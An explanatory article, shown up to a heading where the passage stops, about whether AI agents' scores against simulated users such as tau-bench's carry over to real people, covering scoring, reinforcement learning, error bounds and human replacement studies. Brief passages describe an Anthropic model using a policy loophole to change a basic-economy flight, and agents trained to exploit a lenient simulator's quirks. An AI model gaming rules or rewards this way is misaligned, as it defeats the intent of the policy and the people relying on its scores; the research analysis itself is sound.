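# Do conversation outcomes measured with simulated counterparts hold for real people?

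## What simulated counterparts are and why agents are scored against them

A simulated counterpart is a computer program that plays the other party in a conversation with an AI agent, such as an opposing bargainer, a student, or a customer with a complaint. Researchers call the program a user simulator, or just a simulator, while "counterpart" can mean either a person or a program. The agent's score is computed from how the conversation ended. Developers use these scores to compare agents and train agents to raise them. Agents usually talk to real customers and students later, and one that did well with the simulator may do worse with them.

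### One task in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of this sort, built at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. It has 165 tasks, 115 set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 kinds of product and 1,000 orders, all invented. The shop's agent gets a written policy and fifteen tools, which are functions it can call to do things like look up an order or issue an exchange. A language model, OpenAI's gpt-4, plays the customer, working from a short instruction that the agent never sees.

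In one shop task, the model's instructions are to play Yusuf Rossi, a customer who has received an order and wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no clicky full-size keyboard with RGB lighting is available, he will take one with no backlight. He is "detail-oriented" and wants everything dealt with in one go.

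Yao and colleagues print the whole conversation, with gpt-4o as the agent. The customer opens by mentioning a couple of exchanges. The agent asks for an email address to confirm his identity. His instruction contains none, so the model playing him writes that he is not comfortable sharing it in chat, and he gives his name and zip code instead. He then describes the keyboard he wants. The agent fetches the order and the stock list, finds that keyboard out of stock, and offers two others, one with a white backlight and one with none. He chooses the one with none. The agent describes the exchange, gets his approval and calls the exchange tool, which changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested" and records $3.17 to refund. The customer brings up the thermostat only after this. The agent finds a suitable one, gets his approval, calls the tool again and receives an error,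 because the shop's system exchanges items only in orders with the status "delivered". It passes the case to human staff and the episode ends.

A program then compares the shop's database with the one correct final state, in which a single call has exchanged both items. The two differ, so the agent scores 0. The reward is r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is 1 if the final database matches and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the customer needed. Otherwise, each factor is 0. In another task, a customer wants to know what she would save under each of two options, and the agent fails unless both 54.04 and 41.64 appear in its messages. This scoring works only if the hidden instruction leads to exactly one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked the ones that agents almost never solved.

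Yao and colleagues count this failure as a wrong decision by the agent, which is reasonable because the policy allows one exchange per order and requires the agent to remind the customer to list everything first. But the simulator contributed. If it had named both items in its first message, as the customer's wish to settle everything in one go rather suggests, the same agent might well have made one call and scored 1. A real Mr Rossi could have named both items at once or one at a time. The score of 0 reflects the behavior of both the agent and this simulated customer, and the scoring method doesn't separate their contributions.

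Simulators also make mistakes. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed airline conversations for each of four ways of running the simulated customer, and blamed the simulator for 2 to 4 percent of the failures. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor from the same company, reports a much higher error rate for the shop tasks, 40 percent, with 12 percent critical errors. The two figures may not conflict, because the lower one only assigns blame for conversations that had already failed. In the successor's new telephone-support tasks, the simulated customer has tools of its own, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone. Because the state of the phone constrains what the simulated customer can report, the error rate falls to 16 percent, with 6 percent critical. In both studies an error means a departure from the script, so these rates don't measure how closely a simulator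 resembles a real customer.

The answer key can also be wrong. According to Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in grading or wording. Even a sound key can miss a legitimate solution. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* describes a task in which the rules prohibited modifying basic-economy flights but allowed a change of cabin. An Anthropic model noticed this and changed the cabin first, then the flight. The correct answer in the key was to refuse, so the model lost the point. Anthropic praised this as creative problem solving in a blog post but treats it as exploiting a loophole in its model card. Which description is right depends on what the airline meant by the rule, and comparing databases can't determine that.

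People who take part in the conversation often disagree with the check too. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customer and then asked them how it went. The participants judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that scored 0 to be successes, and 33 percent of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. So part of the gap between scores and customer satisfaction would remain even if every counterpart were human.

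Sierra has since repaired many of the tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes the March 2026 version, which also adds spoken calls and a bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents. In 2024 the best agent averaged 48 percent across the shop and airline tasks, and Sierra now reports about 85 percent for text agents built on reasoning models. On the banking tasks, the best model scored about 25 percent at release, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has since recorded 51.3 percent for Qwen3.8 Max. Where scores are already high, the remaining differences between agents are small, so even minor quirks in a simulator can outweigh them.

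### Outcome rewards and training on them

A number like τ-bench's 0 or 1 is an outcome reward. In customer service, it records whether the agent resolved the request. In a negotiation, it is usually points. Suppose two parties must divide three books, two hats and a ball, and the agent privately values each book at 1 point, each hat at 2 and the ball at 3. The agent earns 7 out of 10 points if it gets the hats and the ball, and nothing if the talks end without a deal. For a tutor, the natural reward is the share of questions the student answers correctly on a test after the lesson, or the improvement over a test taken beforehand.

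These rewards depend on the counterpart to very different degrees. In τ-bench, the reward depends on the database, however the conversation went. In a negotiation, the counterpart has to accept the deal, so a simulator that gives way easily inflates the agent's score. A tutor is scored on what the counterpart learns, so a simulated student both takes the lesson and sits the exam. It is far from clear what it means for a language model to have learned fractions in the last ten minutes, and designers of training experiments have had to work around this problem.

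Developers train on such numbers by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with bookkeeping. The agent holds many conversations, each ends with a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that whatever it did in the better conversations becomes more probable. In the simplest version, the adjustment after one conversation is proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ log p(what the agent wrote and did),

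where R is the reward, b is the average reward, and the last term is the direction in which to nudge the model's parameters to make that same behaviour more likely.

Suppose the agent attempts the Rossi task eight times. In three attempts it asks whether Rossi wants to exchange anything else before it calls the tool, and it scores 1. In the other five it doesn't ask, and it scores 0. Training subtracts the average score, 0.375, from each result, so it reinforces everything the agent did in the three successful conversations with a weight of 0.625 and discourages everything it did in the five failed ones with a weight of 0.375. Training does not single out the question as the cause of success. If the agent also happened to write "Great choice!" in the three successful conversations, that habit is reinforced too, and only many more conversations will separate the useful habit from the accidental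 one. Because those conversations are all with one particular simulator, training cannot distinguish a habit that works only on that simulator from one that would also work on real people.

### Why the counterpart is a program

Training of this kind takes thousands of conversations, and testing takes nearly as many because the test has to be rerun after every change to the agent. At the model prices Yao and colleagues paid, one shop conversation cost 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer. A paid participant would cost much more than 23 cents in wages and would take time to recruit. Bernard (2024), in *Leveraging User Simulation to Develop and Evaluate Conversational Information Access Agents*, makes the usual argument against relying on human studies alone, that they are expensive and hard to reproduce or scale up.

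A simulator can start the same conversation repeatedly from the identical instruction and database, with only the random choice of words varying. Yao and colleagues use this to measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, its ordinary success rate is 75 percent, but its estimated chance of two successes in a row is C(6,2)/C(8,2) = 15/28, or about 54 percent. In their tests, gpt-4o solved 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task in all of eight attempts was under 25 percent. A study with human customers couldn't measure this directly, at least not with the same customers, because a person who has exchanged a keyboard once can't come to the same conversation fresh a second time.

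Companies want the same property for everyday engineering. The Letter Two's *Sierra Debuts Voice Sims to Train AI Agents for Chaotic Customer Calls* (2025) quotes Sierra as saying that teams can repeat its simulated phone calls on every change "just like with unit tests", the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code. Sierra is describing its own product. Its claim of speed is easy to believe, but its claim that agents become more reliable and more empathetic would need evidence from real callers.

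Simulation also keeps an agent's mistakes, such as wrongly canceling a customer's flight, from harming real people. Agents make many mistakes early in training, and Bernard lists avoiding harmful experiences before release among the reasons to simulate.

### Rules, prompts and fine-tuned models

Bernard traces simulators to a 1997 paper by Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini on evaluating spoken dialogue systems. By the 2000s, researchers wanted to use reinforcement learning for the component that chose such a system's next move, and they needed something to train it on. A 2006 survey by Schatzmann and colleagues covered a range of statistical simulators built for that purpose.

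The rule-based design that lasted is the agenda-based simulator, which a group including Schatzmann published in 2007. It holds a goal and an agenda, which is a list of the moves the user still has to make. A rule-based Yusuf Rossi would have the keyboard and the thermostat on his list. If the system asked for a zip code, the program would put that request on top, deal with it, and go back to the keyboard. Some versions, such as the one in the PyDial toolkit, exchange coded meanings with the system instead of words. Agenda-based simulators are easy to inspect, which helps when a score needs explaining. But each one fits only the application it was written for, and its replies vary little.

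From about 2018, researchers tried using neural networks to simulate users. Large language models then made prompted simulators possible, in which a developer tells a general model who it is and what it wants, and lets it talk. The simulated customer in τ-bench works this way. It can improvise a reason for withholding an email address that no one would have thought to write a rule for, and a developer can change its character in a sentence. Barres and colleagues give some of their simulated phone customers a persona with little technical knowledge, and others a persona that is comfortable with technology. Prompted simulators are harder to control, though, and their manner is somewhat unnatural, because the underlying models were trained to be helpful assistants, which is poor preparation for playing an impatient customer.

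Fine-tuned simulators are an attempt to fix this. They are language models trained further on what real people wrote in such conversations, to learn the user's side. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised models (CoSER-8B, UserLM-8B, HumanLike-7B and HumanLM-opinion), tuned for user simulation or for human-like behaviour more broadly. They found them weak at following the complicated instructions that τ-bench gives its simulated customers. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent instead of the customer.

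Bernard argues that a simulator used for testing should resemble people closely, including their poor conversational strategies, while for training the content of its messages matters more than their fluency or variety. The claim about training was reasonable when training changed only the component that picked the agent's next move. It seems doubtful when the agent is itself a language model, because it also learns from the wording.

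### Level, ranking and training gain

Simulated outcomes can hold for real people in three senses. Level transfers when an agent scores about the same in both settings, such as resolving 70 percent of requests with the simulator and 69 percent with people. Ranking transfers when the same agent does better in both settings, even if the simulator's scores are far too high, as when agent A beats agent B by 80 to 70 with the simulator and by 60 to 50 with people. Training gain transfers when training against the simulator also improves results with people. If that training lifts an agent from 50 to 65 with the simulator and from 45 to 55 with people, most of the gain has transferred. A shortfall in any of these is called a sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics.

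Some decisions require simulated scores to match those from real people, while others require only the same ranking. A company estimating how many calls its agent will pass on to human staff needs the simulated rate to be accurate. A team choosing between two models can use inaccurate scores as long as the better model scores higher.

Evidence about whether a simulator gets success rates right often doesn't show whether it ranks agents correctly, and vice versa. Zhou and colleagues tested a single agent, which succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent of the time with simulators. The simulated rate was too high, but if every agent lost the same fourteen points with people, the simulator would still identify the best one. Bernard describes a test of whether a simulator reproduces the known ranking of several variants of an agent. A simulator could pass that test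 even if all its scores were wrong. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest that benchmark publishers compare agents widely in simulation, have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the ranking stays the same.

Measuring training gain resembles ranking two agents, the one before training and the one after. But a simulator that correctly ranks ten independently built agents may still misrank an agent trained with it, because training favors habits that score well with that simulator. To test whether the gain holds for real people, they have to talk to both versions of the agent.

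## Theory: when a score against a simulator should hold for people

Before people have talked to an agent, the reasons to trust its simulated score are theoretical, and most come from reinforcement learning and robotics. Theorists treat the counterpart as the agent's environment, which gives each possible reply with some probability that depends on the conversation so far. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe the users of AI assistants this way in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They note that prompted simulators are almost deterministic, while people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

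Let R be the outcome of a conversation on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the share of the available points that a negotiator wins. J(π) is the average of R when agent π talks to people, and Ĵ(π) is the average when it talks to the simulator. The level transfers if J(π) and Ĵ(π) are close, and the ranking transfers if J and Ĵ put the agents in the same order.

### How small errors add up

Total variation is the usual measure of distance between two reply distributions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of replies. If people accept an offer 90 percent of the time and the simulator 95 percent, and both accept and refuse in the same words, the distance is 0.05. Suppose this distance is at most ε at each of the counterpart's T turns, for every conversation history the agent reaches.

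Now imagine one conversation with a person and one with the simulator, running side by side. It is possible to draw the two replies jointly, so that they are identical with probability at least 1 − ε while each still follows its own distribution. As long as the replies match, the histories match, so the agent writes the same thing in both conversations and the next turn starts level. The conversations part at any given turn with probability at most ε, and therefore at some point in T turns with probability at most Tε. If they never part, the outcomes are equal, and if they do, the outcomes differ by at most 1. So

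|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ Tε.

This is a form of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) prove a finer version for a simulated Cairo in which an AI manager directs two workers by chat. They replace the single ε with the simulator's error in each situation, weighted by how often the agent being tested encounters that situation. The same simulator can therefore be accurate for one agent and badly wrong for another.

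With ten turns and ε = 0.05, Tε = 0.5. By this bound, an agent that scores 0.8 with the simulator could score 0.3 with people, even though the simulator's probabilities are never off by more than five percentage points. Lobel and Parr (2024) tightened the bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The simulated and real conversations stay matched with probability at least (1 − ε)^T, here about 0.60, so the gap is at most 0.40. They also built a pair of environments to show that no smaller bound holds in general. In a customer service version of their construction, a real customer gives up with probability 5 percent at every turn, the simulated one never gives up, and the agent solves every request that survives ten turns. The agent then scores 1 in simulation and 0.60 with people.

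Choosing an agent by its simulated score doubles the possible loss. Let π̂ be the agent that does best in simulation and π* the one that would do best with people. The simulator may underrate π* by up to Tε and overrate π̂ by up to Tε, and it gives π̂ the higher score. Adding the two errors, as Lobel and Parr do, gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2Tε.

With ten turns and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side of the inequality is 1, the whole scale, so it rules nothing out. The tighter version gives 0.80, which is hardly more useful. The argument also needs the simulator to be accurate on the histories that both agents reach, including those of π*, an agent nobody has found yet.

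When a task rewards the agent at every turn instead of once at the end, the bound grows with the square of the number of turns, as Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*. The most an agent can earn also grows with the number of turns, so the bound grows more slowly as a share of that maximum. In the ten-turn example, that share is 0.55.

Current simulators are far from ε = 0.05 if every word counts. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, collected 4,146 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender, and trained a classifier to tell them from simulated ones. It was right 99 percent of the time, and a simpler classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs was right 92 percent of the time. These conversations averaged between three and four turns. At ε = 0.05, the total distance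 over four turns is at most 0.2, so no classifier could be right more than 60 percent of the time on an even mix of real and simulated conversations.

But much of that difference may not affect the outcome. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room where a television plays static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the room badly but still gives every agent its correct score. By the same reasoning, a simulated customer who accepts the offers a real customer would accept, but writes unnaturally tidy sentences, might be good enough. However, an agent built on a language model also reacts to the wording, which could change the outcome.

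### The demand for nine points

The bound is a worst case, and the actual gap may be far smaller for an agent selected without reference to the simulator. Training, however, selects agents by their simulated scores. Suppose an agent and a counterpart divide ten points. The agent makes one demand, and if the counterpart refuses, the negotiation ends in a walkaway and the agent gets nothing. The percentages in this example are invented.

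| Agent's demand | Simulator accepts | Score with simulator | People accept | Score with people | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 95% | 5.7 | 90% | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| 9 points | 90% | 8.1 | 50% | 4.5 | 3.6 |

A developer who checked this simulator with the modest agent would find it very accurate, because the agent's simulated score is 5.7 out of ten and its real score is 5.4. Training against the simulator then produces the agent that demands 9, which raises the simulated score to 8.1 but lowers the real one to 4.5.

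The training rule gradually leads the agent to demand 9. Early on, the agent mostly demands 6 and earns 5.7 on average, but it occasionally demands 9 by chance. If the simulator accepts, the reward is 3.3 above average, and if it refuses, the reward is 5.7 below. With 90 percent acceptance, the net push is 0.9 × 3.3 − 0.1 × 5.7 = +2.4, so training makes the high demand more probable. With real people, who accept the high demand 50 percent of the time, and an average reward of 5.4, the net push would be 0.5 × 3.6 − 0.5 × 5.4 = −0.9, so training would make it less probable.

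Demands for 9 were rare before training and become the norm after it, so checking the simulator against existing conversations can miss large errors. If 95 percent of the recorded demands were for 6 and 5 percent for 9, the simulator's average error in the acceptance rate would be about 7 percentage points, but for the trained agent it is 40. Dann and colleagues make the same point about a simulator that is 99 percent accurate on average but wrong on one crucial step, which an agent can learn to revisit. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a second simulation lemma that divides the error into the learned model's bias and the distance between the agent under test and the agent that generated the data, and training increases that distance.

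Ahmed and Khalil saw a similar problem without any training. Their simulated manager has to get desk lamps built from parts. In an early version, an agent reached the target of five lamps by having light strips taped inside cardboard tubes. It had never tested this design, but the design worked every time in the simulation. The real manager in Cairo had produced two lamps in five shifts. They found that a language model simulating the world tends to make it too easy, so they added setbacks at the rates they had counted in reality. None of their checks measures what they call coverage error, which is error in situations that nobody observed.

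Choosing the agent with the highest simulated score can mislead even when the simulator's errors average zero. Suppose twenty agents would all earn exactly 5 points from people, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the twenty will typically score about 5.9 with the simulator, and all of the excess is error.

Dann and colleagues propose using an optimiser to find and correct a simulator's errors. In each round, one player looks for the agent whose simulated and real scores differ most, and the other corrects the simulator. The researchers prove that finding this agent is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step. On simulated control tasks, the method cut prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. In conversation, the search would take a lot of work, because somebody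 has to find out how people really answer each odd message it turns up.

### Reactions to something new

In the negotiation example, the simulator reacts too weakly to a change in the agent's behaviour. When the agent raises its demand from 6 to 9, acceptance drops by 40 points among people but by only 5 with the simulator. Interventional fidelity is how closely a simulator's reaction to a new action by the agent matches a person's reaction to the same action. A simulator can closely resemble people in recorded conversations and still have low interventional fidelity, or the reverse.

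*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) suggests that a simulator can be less accurate about how often people push back but more accurate about how that rate changes with the chatbot's behavior. Real users of an AI chatbot pushed back 20.5 percent of the time after it challenged something they had said, and 8.2 percent after it endorsed something they had said. A simulator built on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases. It mostly disputed whatever it judged to be false, including opinions it was supposed to hold itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on a smaller sample, pushed back after 43.4 percent of challenges and 23.6 percent of endorsements. Those rates are more than twice the human ones, but the gap of 19.8 points between them is closer to the human gap of 12.3 points than gpt-6-luna's gap of zero. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore looks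 like the better choice for comparing a blunt agent with a flattering one. However, the human data come from recorded conversations in which the chatbot's stance was not random, so part of the human gap may come from the topics on which chatbots disagree.

Choosing a simulator for its realism can make its reactions less accurate. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models predict the answers of 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The models' errors were about the same as ordinary regression's on individual answers, but twice as large on the effects of the messages. The prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The models were small and are now old, and the study tested survey answers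 rather than conversations. Still, a developer who tunes a simulator on transcripts is also selecting for realism.

Simulated people react poorly partly because a language model fills in what its instructions leave out. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to two health coaches. The model plays him as a serious athlete when the coach uses technical language, and as someone less active when the coach speaks in general terms. If the second coach gets a higher satisfaction score, that coach may be better or the man may have become easier to please. In a randomised trial with people, the coach can't change what participants were like before the conversation. Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated user about fixed traits, such as race, after each version of the conversation. If the answers depend on the version,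 the comparison is suspect.

Simulators fine-tuned on logs can also fail when they are conditioned on how a conversation ended. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) show this in *Controllable User Simulation* with the example of a shop. When an agent recommends item 1, customers buy it 80 percent of the time; when it recommends item 0, they buy it only 20 percent of the time. The logs come from an agent that recommended each item equally often, so half the conversations ended in a sale. A developer labels each log "bought" or "left" and trains the simulator to act out its label. A new agent that always recommends item 1 has a true success rate of 80 percent, but the simulator still buys only half the time, because its label is set before the agent says anything. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend conditioning the simulator only on traits that a customer has before the conversation starts,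 or on a mood that the simulator updates turn by turn.

Recorded conversations cannot show whether a simulator reacts realistically to a new agent because, as *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) notes for users of coding agents, a recording does not contain the user's reply to a different agent. Meshi and colleagues therefore built two recommenders, one helpful and one deliberately confusing, and had people talk to both. They then fine-tuned a simulator only on conversations with the helpful recommender and had it talk to the confusing one. The simulator grew more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did, and it adapted more realistically than a prompted simulator. This tests interventional fidelity, but only for one change of agent, and a training run may produce an agent that behaves like neither recommender.

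Such a test is also informative only if the human effect is large enough that a forecast of no effect would fail. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. By a standard equivalence test, 58 predictions matched the human effect, but in 42 of those cases a forecast of no effect would also have passed. Likewise, if people respond almost identically to two agents, a simulator that responds the same way to both will look accurate.

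### People who remember the last conversation

Everything so far assumes that people have one fixed distribution of replies, which a good enough simulator could copy. People who deal with an agent repeatedly have no such distribution, because their replies depend on how it treated them before. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies the general problem, in which deploying a model changes the data it then receives. Its worked example is a classifier, such as one used for credit scoring, where people change their features whenever doing so leaves them better off overall. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) distinguishes such responses from shifts that would have happened without the model.

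In the ten-point example, suppose the agent opens by demanding 9 and drops to 6 if the counterpart refuses. Half of the people who meet it for the first time accept 9, and 90 percent of the rest accept 6, so the agent averages 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 7.2 points. Once people have learned that refusing lowers the demand, they all refuse 9, and the average falls to 5.4, which is what an agent that simply asks for 6 earns from the start. A simulator that copied first-time counterparts perfectly (ε = 0) would still score the haggling agent at 7.2 and rank it well ahead of the agent that asks for 6.

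Experience can also help the agent, for instance when returning customers learn to have their order number ready. Either way, the error doesn't come from poor imitation of single conversations, so better imitation won't remove it. Retraining on fresh logs doesn't fully solve the problem either, because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, the retrained model shifts the data again once it goes live. A simulator could in principle remember earlier conversations, but it would have to learn from them as people do, and checking that requires people who come back. The problem may be slight for an airline's refund line, where most callers ring once in several years.

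### Errors that cancel, and simulators that vary

A simulator that is wrong by the same amount for every agent still ranks them correctly, and it can also do so when the errors differ. Let e(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π) be the simulator's error for agent π. If agent A scores higher than agent B in simulation, that ranking is correct whenever A's lead is larger than e(A) − e(B). In the negotiation example, the lead was 2.4 points and the errors differed by 3.3, so the ranking reversed with real people.

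A simulator that behaves more like real users can be worse at predicting how well agents will do, as Bernard and Balog (2024) found in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*.

A simulator's errors are most likely to cancel when the two agents being compared treat the counterpart in much the same way, as with two versions of a booking agent that differ in how reliably they call the airline's database. Reinforcement learning on outcomes tends to teach an agent new ways of handling people, and the errors are least likely to cancel when one agent has learned these.

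Roboticists have long trained robots in simulators that they know to be inaccurate. To compensate, they use domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's friction and other physical properties from run to run in the hope that the real world will be like one of the variations. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) lists successes in robot control, in handling objects with a robotic hand and in agile walking, all without further training on the real machine. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) proved that this can work under mild conditions with no real-world training data. Memory is important in their theory because an agent that remembers how the world has responded so far can work out which variation it is in and adjust.

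The same idea would fix the negotiator's training. The negotiator would train against two simulators instead of one. The soft one accepts a demand for 9 points in 90 percent of cases and a demand for 6 in 95 percent, while the tough one accepts them in 20 and 85 percent. Averaged over both, demanding 9 earns 4.95 points and demanding 6 earns 5.4, so training would favour the lower demand, as training with people would. Neither simulator behaves like people, who accept 9 half the time, but it is enough that people fall between the two.

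For that, the simulators have to vary in the respects that matter. Ten personas played by one language model may differ in other ways but all share that model's readiness to agree. Human conversation also varies in far more ways than friction does. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) notes that in high-dimensional settings, uniform sampling has an exponentially small chance of drawing a simulator close to reality, so the designer needs strong prior knowledge of reality.

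It recommends training against the worst simulator in the set instead of the average one. In the example, the agent scores 1.8 points against the tough simulator by demanding 9 and 5.1 by demanding 6, so it again settles on 6. But if the set includes a counterpart who refuses everything, every demand scores zero and the agent learns nothing. Another option, which *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* studies, is to fit the range to real data before training. For a negotiator, those data would be people's conversations with an earlier agent, and if that agent rarely demanded 9, they would contain little evidence of how people respond to that demand.

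## Studies that put people in the simulator's place

In a replacement study, people take over the simulator's part while the agent, tasks and scoring stay the same. If the agent's success rate changes by more than chance would explain, the switch to people is the reason. Two research groups have done this with the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, both paying people to play the customers.

### 451 people on τ-bench

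Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies. Each participant read the customer instruction that the simulator would normally get, then played that customer in a chat with the agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three separate batches of participants each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers also ran 31 language models as customers on the same tasks with the same agent.

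The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8 percent of the time, and worse with all four fine-tuned simulators, which had trouble following their instructions.

The human figure may be a little high. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 grade every session for faithful role-play and thoughtful survey answers, and kept only the sessions that passed. One of them also graded 51 sessions by hand, and the filter had kept 34 of the 40 judged good and 2 of the 11 judged bad. Participants who invent details or forget half the instruction tend to fail the filter, and the agent probably also failed in many of their sessions, so the gap would probably be wider without the filter.

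Zhou and colleagues then compared how people and simulators write, under four headings. Communication style covers features such as message length, polite words and dashes. Information pattern covers how much the customer gives away in the first two messages and how many order numbers, email addresses and the like each message contains. Clarification covers expressions of doubt or certainty and the questions the customer asks. Error reaction covers emotional or accusing language and changes of plan, such as offering a different email address. For each feature, if M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate, the score is

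100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

which is 100 when the two are equal. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49.0 percent of messages contained a polite word, against 15.3 percent for people, so the score is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. Only 1.0 percent of its messages had three words or fewer, against 29.0 percent for people, which scores about 7. The score for a heading is the average over its features.

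One pair of conversations illustrates these numbers. The task was to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name and zip code, and for the order number if the customer had it. The participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the same request in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

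The measures are crude. Most count words from fixed lists, and the error-reaction features count an irritated word anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. A simulator's frequent use of dashes also seems unlikely to affect whether the agent exchanges the right keyboard.

### Calibration error

A simulator could do badly on all four headings and still give the agent the right success rate. Zhou and colleagues measure this separately with the calibration error, which is the average absolute difference between the success rates with simulated and real counterparts, taken over groups of tasks of similar difficulty:

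calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|.

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, and s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates in that group with the simulator and with people. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five groups by the agent's average success on each task across all the simulators. The invented example below has 100 tasks in three groups.

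| Tasks | Success with simulator | Success with people | Difference | Share of tasks | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hard | 10% | 25% | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.030 |
| 50 medium | 60% | 45% | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 30 easy | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The calibration error is 0.105. The overall success rates, 59 percent and 54.5 percent, are only 4.5 points apart because the simulator makes the hard tasks too hard and the medium ones too easy, and these mistakes partly cancel. Mistakes in different groups don't cancel in the calibration error, so it can never be smaller than the gap between the overall rates. Mistakes within a group do cancel, so if the agent solves one half of the medium tasks with people and the other half with the simulator, that group adds nothing to the error. The calibration error also has no sign, so by itself it doesn't show whether a simulator is too easy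 or too hard.

Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index is the simple average of the four behaviour scores, the calibration error converted to a score out of 100, and a score for how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the conversation match people's answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest among the simulators, with 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the batches of participants with one another.

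| | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Success rates, 100 × (1 − calibration error) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

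The outcome gap is much smaller than the behaviour gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 28th of the 31 simulators on the index, yet its calibration error was 0.081, the same as for people compared with people. The error was 0.096 for GPT-4o, 0.119 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.339 for GPT-3.5-turbo, the worst of the simulators. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reused 483 of this study's human conversations with a different set of simulators and similarly found that the simulators that looked most human were often not the ones that best reproduced the agent's successes and failures.

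The 0.081 is uncertain, though, because each batch of participants held only one conversation per task, or about 33 per difficulty group if the tasks divide evenly. By a rough calculation, two batches of people with the same underlying success rates would show a calibration error of about 0.08 from chance alone, so the study could hardly detect a smaller gap. The 0.081 is also partly luck, since it is the lowest of 31 results. It is safer to conclude that several simulators come within about ten points of the human success rates than that any one of them matches people.

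A prompt written to correct a simulator's known differences from people can make the simulator worse. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks with instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, using polite words in 28 percent of its messages instead of 44 percent (people on the same tasks: 11 percent). But it now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, used even more dashes, and showed less emotion than before, despite the instruction. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Figures from 50 tasks are evidently unstable, since the same model with its ordinary prompt had a calibration error of 0.102 on the full set of tasks, compared with 0.18 on these 50.

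### When participants disagree with the score

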